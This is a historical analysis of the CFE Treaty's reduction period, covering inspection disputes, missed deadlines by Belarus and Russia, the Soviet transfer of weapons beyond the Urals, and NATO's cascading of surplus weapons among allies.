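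A low number of disputes is good evidence that states destroyed the weapons they presented. It is weaker evidence that they presented everything they should have, because a reduction inspection covered only the weapons the owner brought to the site. To find undeclared weapons, states had to rely on the other kinds of inspection and their own intelligence.

### The dismantled tanks

American inspectors encountered their first ambiguity at Dabrowa Gornicza, Poland, in October 1992. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher and his team arrived to inspect 43 T-55 tanks and found them dismantled, with the parts in stacks. The Poles explained that dismantled tanks were easier to transport and that their wrecking ball worked better on separate parts. Gallagher objected that the treaty required each tank to arrive as a "complete assembly".

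The objection mattered even though the Poles were about to smash all the parts, because the rule was meant to stop states from passing off spare parts as tanks. A stack of 43 hulls, 43 turrets and 43 guns could have come from 43 tanks, or from 40 tanks and three sets of spares. In the second case, the owner would get credit for destroying 43 tanks while keeping three working ones that it should have destroyed. Inspectors could not tell the two cases apart by measuring the damage.

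Serial numbers could not show that the parts had ever belonged to a working tank either, only that inspectors saw the same parts before and after the smashing. The advance notice gave only the number and type of tanks in the batch, whereas a state modifying a helicopter or trainer aircraft to take it out of the count had to give its serial number in advance.

A whole tank was better evidence than a stack of loose parts, though not conclusive. A workshop could assemble a tank from spares, but that would have taken more work.

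Gallagher's team recorded the numbers on the components and watched the smashing for three days, until it could confirm that the Poles had reduced all 43 tanks. This established that the parts were beyond use, but could not fully establish where they had come from. Poland later began presenting its tanks assembled.

The same disagreement arose in March 1994 at Novy Jicin, in the Czech Republic. Technicians had taken 15 T-55 tanks apart and started on another 14 before the Americans arrived. The Czechs argued that every required part was present in one place. They took "complete assembly" to mean a full set of parts, but the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the reduction rules says that the parts must be joined together.

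Inspectors sometimes accepted documents in place of a missing part. In March 1993, Hungary presented 18 old T-34 tanks without breech blocks. The escorts produced records showing that an ironworks had destroyed 86 such blocks in July 1989, before the treaty existed. Gallagher accepted the records and added a comment to the report instead of declaring an ambiguity.

### Vehicles that did not match their photographs

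The other two American ambiguities concerned armoured personnel carriers at Trencin, a Slovak site that the Czechs also used. In September 1993, a team found that six of 50 OT-64 carriers had no turrets, although the photographs that states had exchanged showed them with turrets. The Czech escorts said that technicians had removed the turrets before the treaty was signed, as part of a programme to modify other vehicles.

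Gallagher ran into a similar problem there in November. Slovakia presented 38 OT-62 carriers, ten of which lacked machine-gun turrets. The Slovak escorts explained that the OT-62 came in two versions and only the "A" model had a turret. Gallagher pointed out that the photograph for the OT-62 showed a turret. His team confirmed the destruction of three carriers, including two without turrets, and left the rest for a closing inspection.

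The turrets had little military importance. According to the US analysis, a state could salvage the turret of a personnel carrier armed only with machine guns. But inspectors could not tell whether a vehicle without a turret was incomplete or a model missing from the treaty data. The Joint Consultative Group later corrected the data by approving a separate entry for "OT-62, without turret", so inspectors could check such vehicles against the right description.

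### When another team got there first

Inspections became more awkward when Eastern states began inspecting one another, because hosts sometimes scrapped the remains after an Eastern team's visit, before a NATO team arrived. This had already happened several times at other sites when NATO inspectors met a similar problem at Trencin in autumn 1993. Major Henry Storey led a multinational team there for the closing inspection of 50 OT-64 carriers and learned that a Hungarian team had confirmed the destruction of 44 of them nine days earlier, on 28 September.

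The rules allowed this. The owner had to keep the remains for three days after the reporting period unless inspectors finished with them sooner, and the protocol did not specify which state's inspectors. It limited declared-site and challenge inspections between states in the same group to five a year for each pair of states, but set no such limit on inspections of reductions.

The negotiators had designed the system for two opposing blocs to check each other. By 1993, the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and some of its former members were as interested in their neighbours' armies as in NATO's. NATO governments still considered it a basic principle of the treaty that each group could confirm all of the other's reductions.

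NATO's complaint was reasonable, because it had to rely on another state's account and had no remains left to examine. But the Hungarian inspection was still useful evidence, because Hungary had its own reasons to make sure that Slovakia was destroying its vehicles.

NATO had tried to solve the problem before Storey's visit. Its Verification Coordinating Committee, created in 1990 to coordinate members' inspections and data, invited all the treaty states to a meeting in January 1993. NATO members offered Eastern inspectors places on their teams and in return asked Eastern states not to lead inspections of one another. They also offered to share the reduction data in VERITY, NATO's verification database.

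The offer saved Eastern states the expense of organising their own inspections. Wallner notes that these states had on average received more than twice as many inspections as they had carried out, and that Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had carried out none.

Joint inspections began on 16 March 1993, when inspectors from Poland, Hungary and Azerbaijan joined an Italian-led team at a declared site in Romania. In November 1993, a Hungarian officer, Gabor Nagy, served on an American team at Trencin, where earlier that autumn Hungarian inspectors had reached the remains before a NATO team did. By September 1994, joint teams had conducted almost 200 inspections, according to NATO (1994).

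With shared teams, both groups could see a reduction for themselves before the owner scrapped the evidence. But Eastern states still inspected each other, so NATO members also began sending inspectors to join Eastern-led teams. The United States held back at first, fearing that joining would encourage more such inspections. It changed its policy in May 1994 because refusing meant losing chances to inspect, as Harahan and Kuhn recount. According to Wallner, NATO inspectors had joined 20 inspections of one Eastern state by another by the end of the reduction period.

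The VERITY database helped NATO governments learn about inspections they had missed. In June 1994, most treaty states agreed to record their inspections there, and every Eastern state except Moldova used its access. A NATO government could then look up what a Hungarian team had reported from a Slovak site, although it still could not examine vehicles that Slovakia had already scrapped.

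## Did states finish within the 40 months?

Inspectors could confirm that a state had destroyed the weapons it presented, but the state also had to present enough of them on time. Most states met the November 1995 deadline, but six successor states of the Soviet Union missed their targets. Together, the treaty's 30 parties still eliminated about as many weapons as it required.

### The schedule

Article VIII of the treaty set a minimum for each of three phases, counted from 17 July 1992, when states began applying the treaty.

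| Deadline | Months elapsed | Share of liability eliminated | Average pace needed in the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% a month |
| November 1994 | 28 | 60% | 2.9% a month |
| November 1995 | 40 | 100% | 3.3% a month |

The slow start left time to set up reduction sites and train crews. The minimums applied to each state and each category of weapon separately, so a state could not make up for destroying too few tanks by scrapping extra guns. Within a category, a state could start with its oldest and least useful weapons.

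During the first 120 days, called the baseline validation period, inspectors visited units and bases to check states' declarations. A state could carry out reductions at no more than two sites at once during this period, and at up to 20 afterwards. Rapid destruction would have changed the numbers that inspectors were trying to confirm.

Each state had to announce its reduction liability within 30 days. It could later lower that number only if other states in its group raised their liabilities by the same number, or added that many weapons to their holdings without exceeding their ceilings. On paper, therefore, every surplus weapon was accounted for, because some state had to keep it or eliminate it.

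States that converted armoured combat vehicles to civilian use had longer to finish. The vehicles counted as reduced once workers had partially destroyed them, and the state had until month 64 to complete the conversion or scrap them.

### Progress at each deadline

In November 1993, every state except Armenia and Azerbaijan met the 25% minimum, according to the *Chronology* in Harahan and Kuhn's history. A year later, all but two states had reached 60%. Wallner puts the parties' combined progress after the second phase at more than 70%, or about 35,000 weapons, which left less than 30% for the final year instead of the 40% the schedule allowed.

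NATO members moved faster than the Eastern states. The United States finished on 12 November 1993, two years early, because it had passed most of its surplus to allies and had only about 640 old weapons to destroy. Germany, which had the largest liability after Russia, finished in May 1995. By the end of March 1995, NATO members had completed 90% of their reductions and the Eastern states 70%. The gap is unsurprising because the Eastern states had far more weapons to eliminate and much weaker economies.

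On 12 September 1995, Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan announced that they would miss the final deadline. Kazakhstan's difficulty concerned weapons outside the treaty area, and Kazakhstan does not appear among the states that missed their quotas.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals range from about 47,000 to 65,000 weapons because they measure different things. Wallner gives the lowest total, and Harahan and Kuhn give a somewhat higher one. The parties reported their own total in the *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996). The highest total comes from *Residual Levels*, another part of Harahan and Kuhn's history, and measures the drop in states' declared holdings.

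| Source | End date | Weapons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallner | November 1995 | 47,424 | Reductions, equal to 95% of those required |
| Harahan and Kuhn | November 1995 | 50,170 | Reductions and decommissioned weapons |
| *Final Document* | May 1996 | More than 58,000 | Reductions, including those after the deadline |
| *Residual Levels* | November 1995 | 64,854 | Fall in declared holdings, whatever the reason |

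Wallner, who puts reductions at 95% of the requirement, and Harahan and Kuhn, who say the parties collectively exceeded their quotas, may be using the same target and differ only on what counted towards it. If 47,424 weapons were 95% of the requirement, the requirement was about 49,900, just below Harahan and Kuhn's total of 50,170.

Harahan and Kuhn's total includes decommissioned weapons, which states had taken out of service and were holding for disposal. The treaty treated decommissioning separately from reduction. Their total is also approximate, because it adds up five rounded figures, such as "more than 19,200" tanks. Wallner gives exact numbers for each category, and his total is probably the better guide to the reductions themselves.

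On the day of the deadline, Clinton (1995) announced in *Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* that the parties had destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. That was a slight exaggeration, because the number included weapons that states had converted, reclassified or put on display.

The review conference's figure implies almost 8,000 further reductions in six months, or about 1,300 a month. That is close to the average over the previous 40 months, so the figure is plausible. According to Harahan and Kuhn, Belarus, Ukraine and Russia still had to complete their reductions, while Poland and Romania kept cutting because they had more weapons than their armies needed.

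Declared holdings fell by nearly 15,000 more weapons than Harahan and Kuhn counted as reductions, because withdrawals and exports also lowered holdings. American holdings in Europe fell by 8,128, though the United States destroyed only about 640 weapons there. The encyclopedia entry *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* puts withdrawals at 15,000 weapons, which would explain the whole difference. The figures cannot match exactly, because some states bought new weapons and because Armenia and Georgia did not file the declarations needed for a comparison.

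### The states that fell short

Harahan and Kuhn name six states that missed their quotas: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The parties' joint statement of 17 November 1995 named all of these except Georgia. Georgia had experienced fighting during the period, disputed the number of weapons attributed to it, and did not declare its holdings in 1992 or 1995.

Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war over Nagorno-Karabakh for much of the period. Shortly after the deadline, Armenia exceeded its limit by 65 armoured combat vehicles, while Harahan and Kuhn put Azerbaijan's excess at 615 vehicles and 58 artillery pieces. Azerbaijan's declared holdings had grown by 1,142 weapons since 1992.

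Azerbaijan never declared a reduction liability, but it acknowledged receiving weapons from Russia and Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, a US compliance report concluded that these weapons implied a liability of at least 1,000 items. In December 1997, Azerbaijan still exceeded its limits by 316 items.

Russia and Ukraine had not agreed on how to divide the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, whose marines and coastal defence units had tanks and other heavy weapons. Ukraine argued that it could not reduce this equipment until it knew which part it owned. The two countries reached an agreement on 25 November 1995, eight days after the deadline.

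Wallner considers Russia to have met its reduction liability if the fleet's weapons are excluded. This helps explain why Harahan and Kuhn's history lists Russia and Ukraine both among the states that missed their quotas and among those that cut more than the treaty required.

Some states also lowered their reduction liabilities by reclassifying weapons. The treaty did not count weapons awaiting export, so a state could exclude surplus tanks by declaring them for sale. Russia listed several hundred weapons as due for removal from the treaty area, although Wallner points out that the treaty had no such category.

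### Belarus and the cost of compliance

When the successor states divided the Soviet arsenal, Belarus, a country of about 10 million people, received 3,457 tanks, 3,824 armoured combat vehicles, 1,562 artillery pieces and 390 aircraft. It had to eliminate 3,758 weapons and expected this to cost $33 million. It opened four reduction centres, but its economy collapsed in 1992 and 1993. The parties approved cheaper methods in 1993, but Belarus was still short of money and began asking other countries for it.

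According to *Cost of TLE Reductions*, Belarus first asked for Nunn-Lugar funds, which the United States provided to help Soviet successor states dismantle weapons. The United States did not respond, because it did not want to set a precedent of paying for all of the successor states' reductions. Belarus then proposed a voluntary fund for the treaty states to pay into, but only Russia and Ukraine actively supported it.

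In March 1994, Belarus threatened to declare force majeure, meaning that circumstances beyond its control prevented it from meeting its obligations. Later that month, US Defense Secretary William Perry committed $5 million each to Belarus and Ukraine. Belarus's share was about 15% of what it expected to spend, but it was enough to keep the work going through 1994.

On 23 February 1995, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus suspended all reductions. He called the cost "economically unjust" because Belarus had not produced the weapons the Soviet Union left behind. Within days, a deputy foreign minister said work could resume if money arrived immediately. NATO governments protested without effect, and Belarus replied that it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them.

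Work resumed on 15 October, after a pause of nearly eight months. The German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, had visited Minsk in August. Harahan and Kuhn write that he left without making a commitment, while Wallner credits German assurances and a first delivery of technical aid with restarting the work.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Compliance Roundup*, Belarus reported around the time of the deadline that it had destroyed 1,303 tanks, 1,001 armoured vehicles and 84 combat aircraft, between 64% and 69% of the number required in each category.

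Ten days after the joint statement named Belarus as non-compliant, Belarus submitted a plan to finish by 26 April 1996. The Joint Consultative Group accepted the plan, and the United States and Germany agreed to help, but Belarus also missed the new deadline.

The Belarus Foreign Ministry's *Conventional Arms Control and Confidence- Security-Building Measures* gives final reduction figures of 1,773 tanks, 1,341 armoured vehicles and 130 aircraft. The total of 3,244 weapons is 514 fewer than the original liability. Planned exports may explain part of the gap. In 1996, Belarus listed almost 300 tanks as awaiting export, but it then exchanged almost 150 of them for tanks in active units. The US compliance report questioned whether Belarus intended to export the tanks.

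Belarus was short of money, but it also used the halt to bargain. The treaty had no fund for a state that could not afford its reductions, and the other parties could do little except criticise Belarus publicly or pay. Lukashenko's complaint about fairness had some merit, because the Soviet government that had accepted the obligation no longer existed.

### Liabilities that did not add up

At a conference in Oslo in June 1992, the parties agreed to proceed with ratification on the understanding that the successor states' liabilities would add up to the Soviet Union's. Figures in *Reduction Years* show that the liabilities declared in December 1992 did not match that total.

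| Category | Soviet liability | Successor states' liabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 7,575 | 5,786 | −1,789 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 9,890 | 9,071 | −819 |
| Artillery | 763 | 831 | +68 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,461 | 1,862 | +401 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 115 | +115 |

The successor states had divided both the Soviet Union's weapons and the right to keep them, but not always in the same proportions. As a result, Russia had too many helicopters, although the Soviet Union as a whole had been within its limit. Russia declared 1,005 in July 1992, 115 above its ceiling of 890, according to Felgenhauer (2015), in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*.

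The missing tanks were a more serious problem because they made up almost a quarter of the Soviet tank liability. After two years of talks, there were still 1,933 tanks and armoured combat vehicles that no state had agreed to eliminate. The treaty's accounting rule could not close the gap because it relied on states to notify their liabilities, and Armenia and Azerbaijan notified none. If Wallner's requirement leaves out these 1,933 weapons, adding them would lower his completion rate from 95% to about 91%.

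At the 1996 review conference, the parties expressed concern about weapons "unaccounted for and uncontrolled within the Treaty". The matter was still unsettled at the second review conference in 2001, where the parties gave it special emphasis (Lachowski 2008, *Conventional arms control*).

### The flank dispute

Russia was also out of compliance in November 1995 because of where it kept its weapons. Harahan and Kuhn report that the treaty allowed it 1,380 armoured combat vehicles in its districts on the northern and southern flanks, of which only 580 could be in active units. These districts covered more than half of Russia's European territory but could hold only 20% of its treaty-limited weapons.

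The Soviet Union had accepted these limits in 1990, when it still controlled the whole Caucasus. In September 1993, President Boris Yeltsin asked Western leaders to help change them, citing instability in the region. Turkey and Norway, which bordered the districts, objected most strongly. In December 1994, Russia invaded Chechnya, and within a month it had sent in more than 40,000 soldiers and police. By spring 1995, its weapons there far exceeded the flank limits, which became binding that November.

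The parties reached a compromise at the review conference in May 1996. They made the flank zone smaller and allowed Russia 4,397 armoured combat vehicles in the original zone until May 1999, and 3,700 after that. In return, Russia accepted up to ten extra inspections a year and agreed to report its holdings there more often. Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan raised concerns about Russia's intentions, according to Harahan and Kuhn.

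The compromise kept Russia in the treaty but rewarded it for exceeding a limit. It also did not end the violations. Lachowski writes that Russia was formally in breach of the new flank agreement from the day the lower limits took effect in 1999.

### How much did the treaty cause?

Europe's armies were also shrinking for reasons other than the treaty. Harahan and Kuhn compare the declared holdings of six large states at the start and end of the reduction period.

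| State | July 1992 | November 1995 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | 41% |
| Germany | 22,300 | 8,599 | 61% |
| Ukraine | 18,341 | 13,950 | 24% |
| United States | 12,846 | 4,718 | 63% |
| Romania | 10,603 | 5,308 | 50% |
| France | 8,219 | 7,080 | 14% |

Harahan and Kuhn warn against crediting the treaty with all of these cuts. They attribute Russia's cuts largely to economic and political upheaval, and America's to the Gulf War and the shrinking of its forces after the Cold War. The Gulf War had ended more than a year before July 1992, so it probably explains little of the American decline in the table.

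By November 1995, NATO's holdings were 27% below its combined limits and the Eastern group's were 7% below. The treaty gave states no reason to go below their ceilings, which suggests that they also cut weapons for other reasons. The United States had an initial reduction liability of 2,382 weapons, but its holdings fell by 8,128, so the treaty required at most 29% of the American cuts.

In Russia's case, by contrast, the treaty required about four fifths of the fall in weapon holdings. Russia's ceilings, as Felgenhauer gives them, add up to 28,635 weapons, so it had to remove 14,057 of the weapons it declared in 1992. Its holdings fell by 17,336.

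Even so, Russia might have retired many of those weapons without a treaty. In early 1990, months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its forces from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, including about 2,000 tanks. Troop numbers also fell sharply, although a separate 1992 agreement let each state choose its own ceiling. By late 1995, Russia had 818,471 troops in the treaty area, well below its ceiling of 1,450,000. Wallner attributes the fall in troop numbers across Europe mainly to tight budgets.

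But a government that retires a tank to save money has no reason to spend more cutting it up in front of foreign inspectors. It can store the tank or try to sell it, as Belarus wanted to do. The Soviet Union had separately pledged to destroy weapons east of the Urals without inspections, and by the end of 1995 Russia had eliminated only about a third of them. The comparison is imperfect because those weapons were already outside the treaty area, but it suggests that the treaty affected what states did with surplus weapons more than how many weapons they decided they no longer needed.

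### The end of the treaty

In 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national and territorial ones. It never took effect because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia met its commitments to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Former Warsaw Pact members joined NATO but still counted in the Eastern group, an arrangement that Russia called absurd.

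In April 2007, President Vladimir Putin proposed suspending Russia's participation, amid a dispute over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. He signed a decree suspending it in July, and Russia stopped inspections and notifications that December. Felgenhauer argues that inspections could have given warning of Russia's invasion of Georgia in August 2008. In March 2015, Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group.

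Russia gave notice of full withdrawal on 9 June 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and left on 7 November, according to Norway's ambassador (Karlsen, 2023, *Statement on the Norwegian suspension of the CFE treaty*). NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary", because they could not keep observing a treaty that Russia did not.

The US suspension took effect on 7 December. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, justified it by citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Belarus suspended its participation in May 2024 (AFP, *Belarus halts participation in European military treaty*, 2024).

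These decisions ended most of the limits and inspections but could not restore the weapons states had already destroyed. To replace them, a state would have to build or buy more, or refurbish others it had kept.

Lachowski credits the treaty with inspiring regional arms control in Central Asia and the Balkans, where the arrangements were still working smoothly in 2007. A 2025 paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) suggests that the treaty's definitions and procedures could one day serve as a model for a ceasefire in Ukraine.

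## What happened to surplus weapons that were moved instead of destroyed?

The CFE Treaty limited the weapons each state could hold in one region, so a state could meet its limit by moving weapons out of the region as well as by destroying them. The Soviet Union moved weapons east of the Urals before it signed. NATO members passed surplus weapons to each other, and several states sold surplus weapons or declared them for sale.

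### The move beyond the Urals

Between January 1989 and the treaty's signing in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces out of the treaty area, or 57,300 weapons in total, according to its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The *Reduction Years* chapter of Harahan and Kuhn's history gives a total of more than 57,000, but another chapter gives more than 50,000 for the final months of the negotiations. The lower figure may cover a shorter period, because the Soviet count starts two months before the talks opened.

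The move was legal because no state had yet signed the treaty. The Soviet government attributed it to unilateral cuts, the withdrawal from Eastern Europe, and a new defensive doctrine. Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, and their equipment had to be moved. But moving tanks east of the Urals before signature also reduced the number the Soviet Union would have to destroy.

If the weapons had stayed in Europe, Moscow would have had to destroy most of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* (2003). The Soviet liability for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery was 18,228. Under the same ceilings, it would have been about 75,500 if the 57,300 weapons that were moved had stayed. The Soviet Union moved more weapons than all 30 parties together had eliminated by November 1995. The move may also have made agreement easier, because the Soviet Union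 might have refused to sign a treaty that required it to destroy four times as much.

The Soviet government handed 20,800 of the weapons to units in the east and put most of the rest in storage. As a result, troops in Russia's Far Eastern Military District had so many weapons that they did not need to repair broken ones, the district's deputy commander said in 1995 (Lunev, 1995, *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*).

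NATO governments worried that the weapons could quickly return to Europe. In March 1991, the British minister Douglas Hogg told parliament that the stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty" but potentially threatening (Hansard, 1991). Some observers suspected that the move was an attempt to get around the treaty, since no other state had moved weapons out of the area in this way.

### Weapons under a different command

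The data the Soviet Union provided when it signed the treaty also left out more than 6,000 weapons that were still in Europe. They belonged to organisations such as the naval infantry, the coastal defence forces and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated land-based nuclear missiles. The Soviet government argued that the treaty did not cover these organisations' weapons.

The Soviet Union later agreed to count some of these weapons, including those of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. But it still excluded almost 5,500, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. The other 21 signatories replied that neither the treaty's text nor the record of the negotiations supported this reading. If they had accepted it, any state could have excluded a tank by assigning it to the navy.

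Many governments, including the US government, stopped work on ratification. In May 1991, General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, flew to Washington to negotiate. Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, writes that President Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered Moiseyev not to come home without a solution. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, had said the naval infantry would be disarmed only over his dead body. US Secretary of State James Baker and his Soviet counterpart, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, reached an agreement on 1 June.

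### The two pledges of June 1991

On 14 June 1991, the Soviet government made two pledges in Vienna, one for each dispute. Ratification could then go ahead.

| | Naval and coastal weapons | Weapons east of the Urals |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Legally binding | Political |
| Promise | Cap these holdings and reduce 3,738 weapons to offset them | Destroy or convert at least 14,500 weapons |
| Place | Partly in the treaty area, partly east of it | East of the Urals |
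| Checks | Inspectors in the treaty area, satellites elsewhere | Satellites |
| Deadline | 40 months after the treaty took effect | End of 1995 |

The drafters marked the difference in legal status by writing that the Soviet Union "shall" act in the binding pledge, as in the treaty itself, and "will" act in the political one. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that breaking the binding pledge would not necessarily break the treaty, but could give other states grounds to withdraw from it. A breach of the political pledge would have given them reason to protest, but no legal claim. The wording of the eastern pledge and most accounts of it indicate that it was political, although Harahan and Kuhn at one point call it a "legal declaration".

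The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) sets out the binding pledge. It capped naval infantry and coastal defence holdings at their 1990 level of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Soviet Union then had to cut the same numbers from its forces in Europe, in addition to the cuts the treaty already required. For example, its tanks in the area, including naval tanks, could not exceed its original ceiling of 13,150. The arrangement met the ceilings without forcing either side to admit that it had misread the treaty.

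Some of these extra reductions were easy. The Soviet Union could remove 753 MT-LB armoured carriers from the count by replacing the seats on one side with welded-in ammunition racks, so that each carried fewer soldiers. It had to make half of the other reductions in the treaty area under the normal rules. For the rest, it could withdraw the weapons to the east and destroy an equal number there. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks was 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467.

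The statement was also meant to prevent similar disputes. Apart from a few listed exceptions, every land-based weapon of the five limited kinds in the area would count toward the treaty's limits, whichever organisation held it. The US analysis calls this in many ways the most important provision. One exception was the 1,701 armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces. The Soviet Union had to cap their number but did not have to offset them with other cuts.

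By early 1997, Russia had reduced all 2,510 weapons in its share of the naval reductions, according to the 1997 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Ukraine was responsible for the remaining 1,228 and had reduced none of them because of the dispute over the Black Sea Fleet.

### What the eastern pledge required

The political pledge covered 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces. This was about a quarter of the weapons moved, ranging from 37% of the tanks to 9% of the armoured vehicles. Any such weapons east of the Urals counted, so the Soviet Union could scrap old tanks that had always been there and keep better ones it had just brought from Europe.

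The Soviet government also promised not to turn the stored weapons into a strategic reserve. It would store tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately rather than in sets ready to equip whole units. A force needs all three to fight, so this would have slowed any attempt to send complete units back to Europe.

Other states had no right to inspect the eastern reductions. The Soviet Union promised "sufficient visible evidence" that it had destroyed the weapons or made them unusable, and advance notice of where it would do this work. The binding pledge used the same phrase for reductions in the east. American and Soviet negotiators had agreed that the phrase meant evidence visible from satellites, or from aircraft if states agreed on a system of observation flights. The Treaty on Open Skies would have allowed such flights, but it had not taken effect by 1996, so NATO governments relied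 on satellites.

They knew from advance notice where to look, and a satellite could photograph rows of dismembered tanks. But it could not measure the cut in a gun breech or match a wreck to a serial number, as an inspector could.

### Decay as a method of reduction

Harahan and Kuhn describe little activity to eliminate the weapons in the first year and only slightly more in the second. In November 1995, General Dmitri Kharchenko announced that Russia would miss the deadline because it lacked the money, and asked for three more years. He said Russia had eliminated fewer than a third of the weapons, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow to Violate Another Arms Control Deadline* (1995).

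| Category | Pledged | Eliminated by November 1995 | Eliminated by March 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 6,000 | 1,141 | 2,733 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,500 | 608 | 1,837 |
| Artillery | 7,000 | 2,709 | 4,289 |
| Total | 14,500 | 4,458 | 8,859 |

Wallner writes that Russia put the related costs at about 30 million marks. That was less than the $33 million Belarus expected to pay for its own reductions, which covered far fewer weapons. Kharchenko also argued that the remaining equipment posed no threat, because exposure to the weather and lack of maintenance had made it useless.

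At the review conference in May 1996, the other parties largely accepted this argument. The *Final Document* contains a Russian statement under which a weapon in the east would count as eliminated if Russia met any one of five conditions:

- Russia destroyed or converted the weapon and left sufficient visible evidence.
- Russia had already destroyed it and could provide satisfactory documents.
- Russia left a tank or armoured vehicle outdoors with its hatches and engine covers open, and invited experts to examine a random sample before it scrapped the vehicles.
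- Experts visited at Russia's invitation to count weapons that were already derelict.
- Russia transferred the weapon to another treaty state inside the treaty area, and both states notified the others.

Wallner says the third option accepted "simple decay" as a reduction method. Rain and snow entering through open hatches would eventually ruin a tank's engine, wiring and sights, but would do much less harm to its armour and gun. In Europe, a state normally had to make specific cuts to the gun, turret and hull before a tank stopped counting under the treaty. A tank left exposed in the east needed none of these cuts, although experts could look inside a sample and Russia was still supposed to scrap the vehicles in the end.

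The transfer option was even more generous, because transferred weapons could stay in working order and would count against the recipient's ceiling instead. Russia also planned to provide documents for weapons it had destroyed west of the Urals after the November 1995 deadline, so some reductions in Europe could count towards the eastern pledge.

The new deadline was 2000. Russia was to work with Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had become responsible for some of the weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. If Russia fell short on tanks, it could substitute up to 2,300 armoured combat vehicles beyond the 1,500 it had already promised. The parties would then treat the pledge as broadly complete, but Russia would still have to eliminate the missing tanks later. Russia set no date for this, and the timing would depend on the tanks' remaining service life and the money available.

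Wallner calls this substitution rule a novelty in arms control. The conference chairman issued a statement that it would not affect other arms control obligations. The rule favoured Russia because a personnel carrier is generally much less powerful than a tank.

The number of weapons that Russia had eliminated nearly doubled between November 1995 and March 1997, though some of the increase may have come from the easier rules rather than faster work. In exchange for accepting a lower standard, NATO governments got on-site visits by Western experts to weapons they had previously seen only from space. SIPRI reports that these visits confirmed that Russia was keeping to the terms.

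Russia formally met the pledge in 2000, according to Lachowski and Martin Sjögren. In June 2003, it announced that the tank reductions were complete, with 6,064 destroyed, including 230 that Kazakhstan had scrapped. The United States and its NATO allies confirmed the announcement. The last tanks were destroyed seven and a half years after the original deadline.

### Passing weapons to allies

The treaty let a state transfer surplus weapons to another member of its group, a practice known as cascading. The donor then had fewer reductions to make, while the recipient had to make any needed to stay under its own ceiling. NATO organised the largest programme, which aimed to avoid the cost of destruction, modernise its members' armies and standardise their equipment.

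| Donor | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,994 | 636 | 180 | Greece, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Turkey |
| Germany | 287 | 437 | 131 | Denmark, Greece, Norway, Portugal, Turkey |
| Netherlands | 169 | 104 | 171 | Greece, Portugal |
| Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 | Turkey |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 | |

Suppose one NATO member had 100 tanks over its treaty ceiling, and an ally was 40 under its own. Without a transfer, the first state would have had to destroy all 100. If it gave them to the ally instead, the ally could add 40 to its forces and scrap 60 of its own older tanks to make room for the rest. Together they would destroy 60 tanks instead of 100, and keep all of the donor's newer ones.

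Greece and Turkey received about three quarters of the transferred weapons, and both eliminated more tanks than they received. Turkey received 1,017 tanks and eliminated 1,060, while Greece received 840 and eliminated 1,099, according to the transfer figures and SIPRI's table of reductions. The programme aimed to modernise their armies, so the tanks they scrapped were presumably older than the ones they received.

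NATO still had to meet its ceilings when members cascaded surplus weapons to one another. Cascading reduced destruction to what those ceilings required for the alliance as a whole, and it let members destroy the least useful tanks from several armies. The treaty counted old and new tanks equally, so an army could become stronger while its number of tanks fell. The treaty was meant to reduce the risk of war in Europe, but Greece and Turkey, which were rivals as well as allies, each gained more modern equipment from it.

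Wallner writes that Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to allies. The German transfers in the table total 855 weapons, only about a tenth as many as the 8,586 it reduced. Wallner may have had other deals in mind, but these figures suggest that Germany dealt with most of its surplus through reductions.

Similar transfers seemed impossible in the East after the Warsaw Pact broke up, but they increased from late spring 1995 as the deadline approached. SIPRI reports that Russia gave Bulgaria 100 T-72 tanks and 100 infantry fighting vehicles. It also offered 12 attack helicopters, which Bulgaria reportedly refused because they were in poor condition and would be expensive to maintain.

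In April 1996, Hungary announced that it was buying 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus at a reduced price to replace older T-55s. The sale helped Belarus get rid of tanks it was struggling to pay to destroy. Russia also repaid debts to former allies with weapons, including eight MiG-29 fighters that went to Slovakia.

### Selling the surplus

A state that sold a weapon outside the treaty area avoided the cost of destroying it, as Belarus had hoped to do, and might make a profit.

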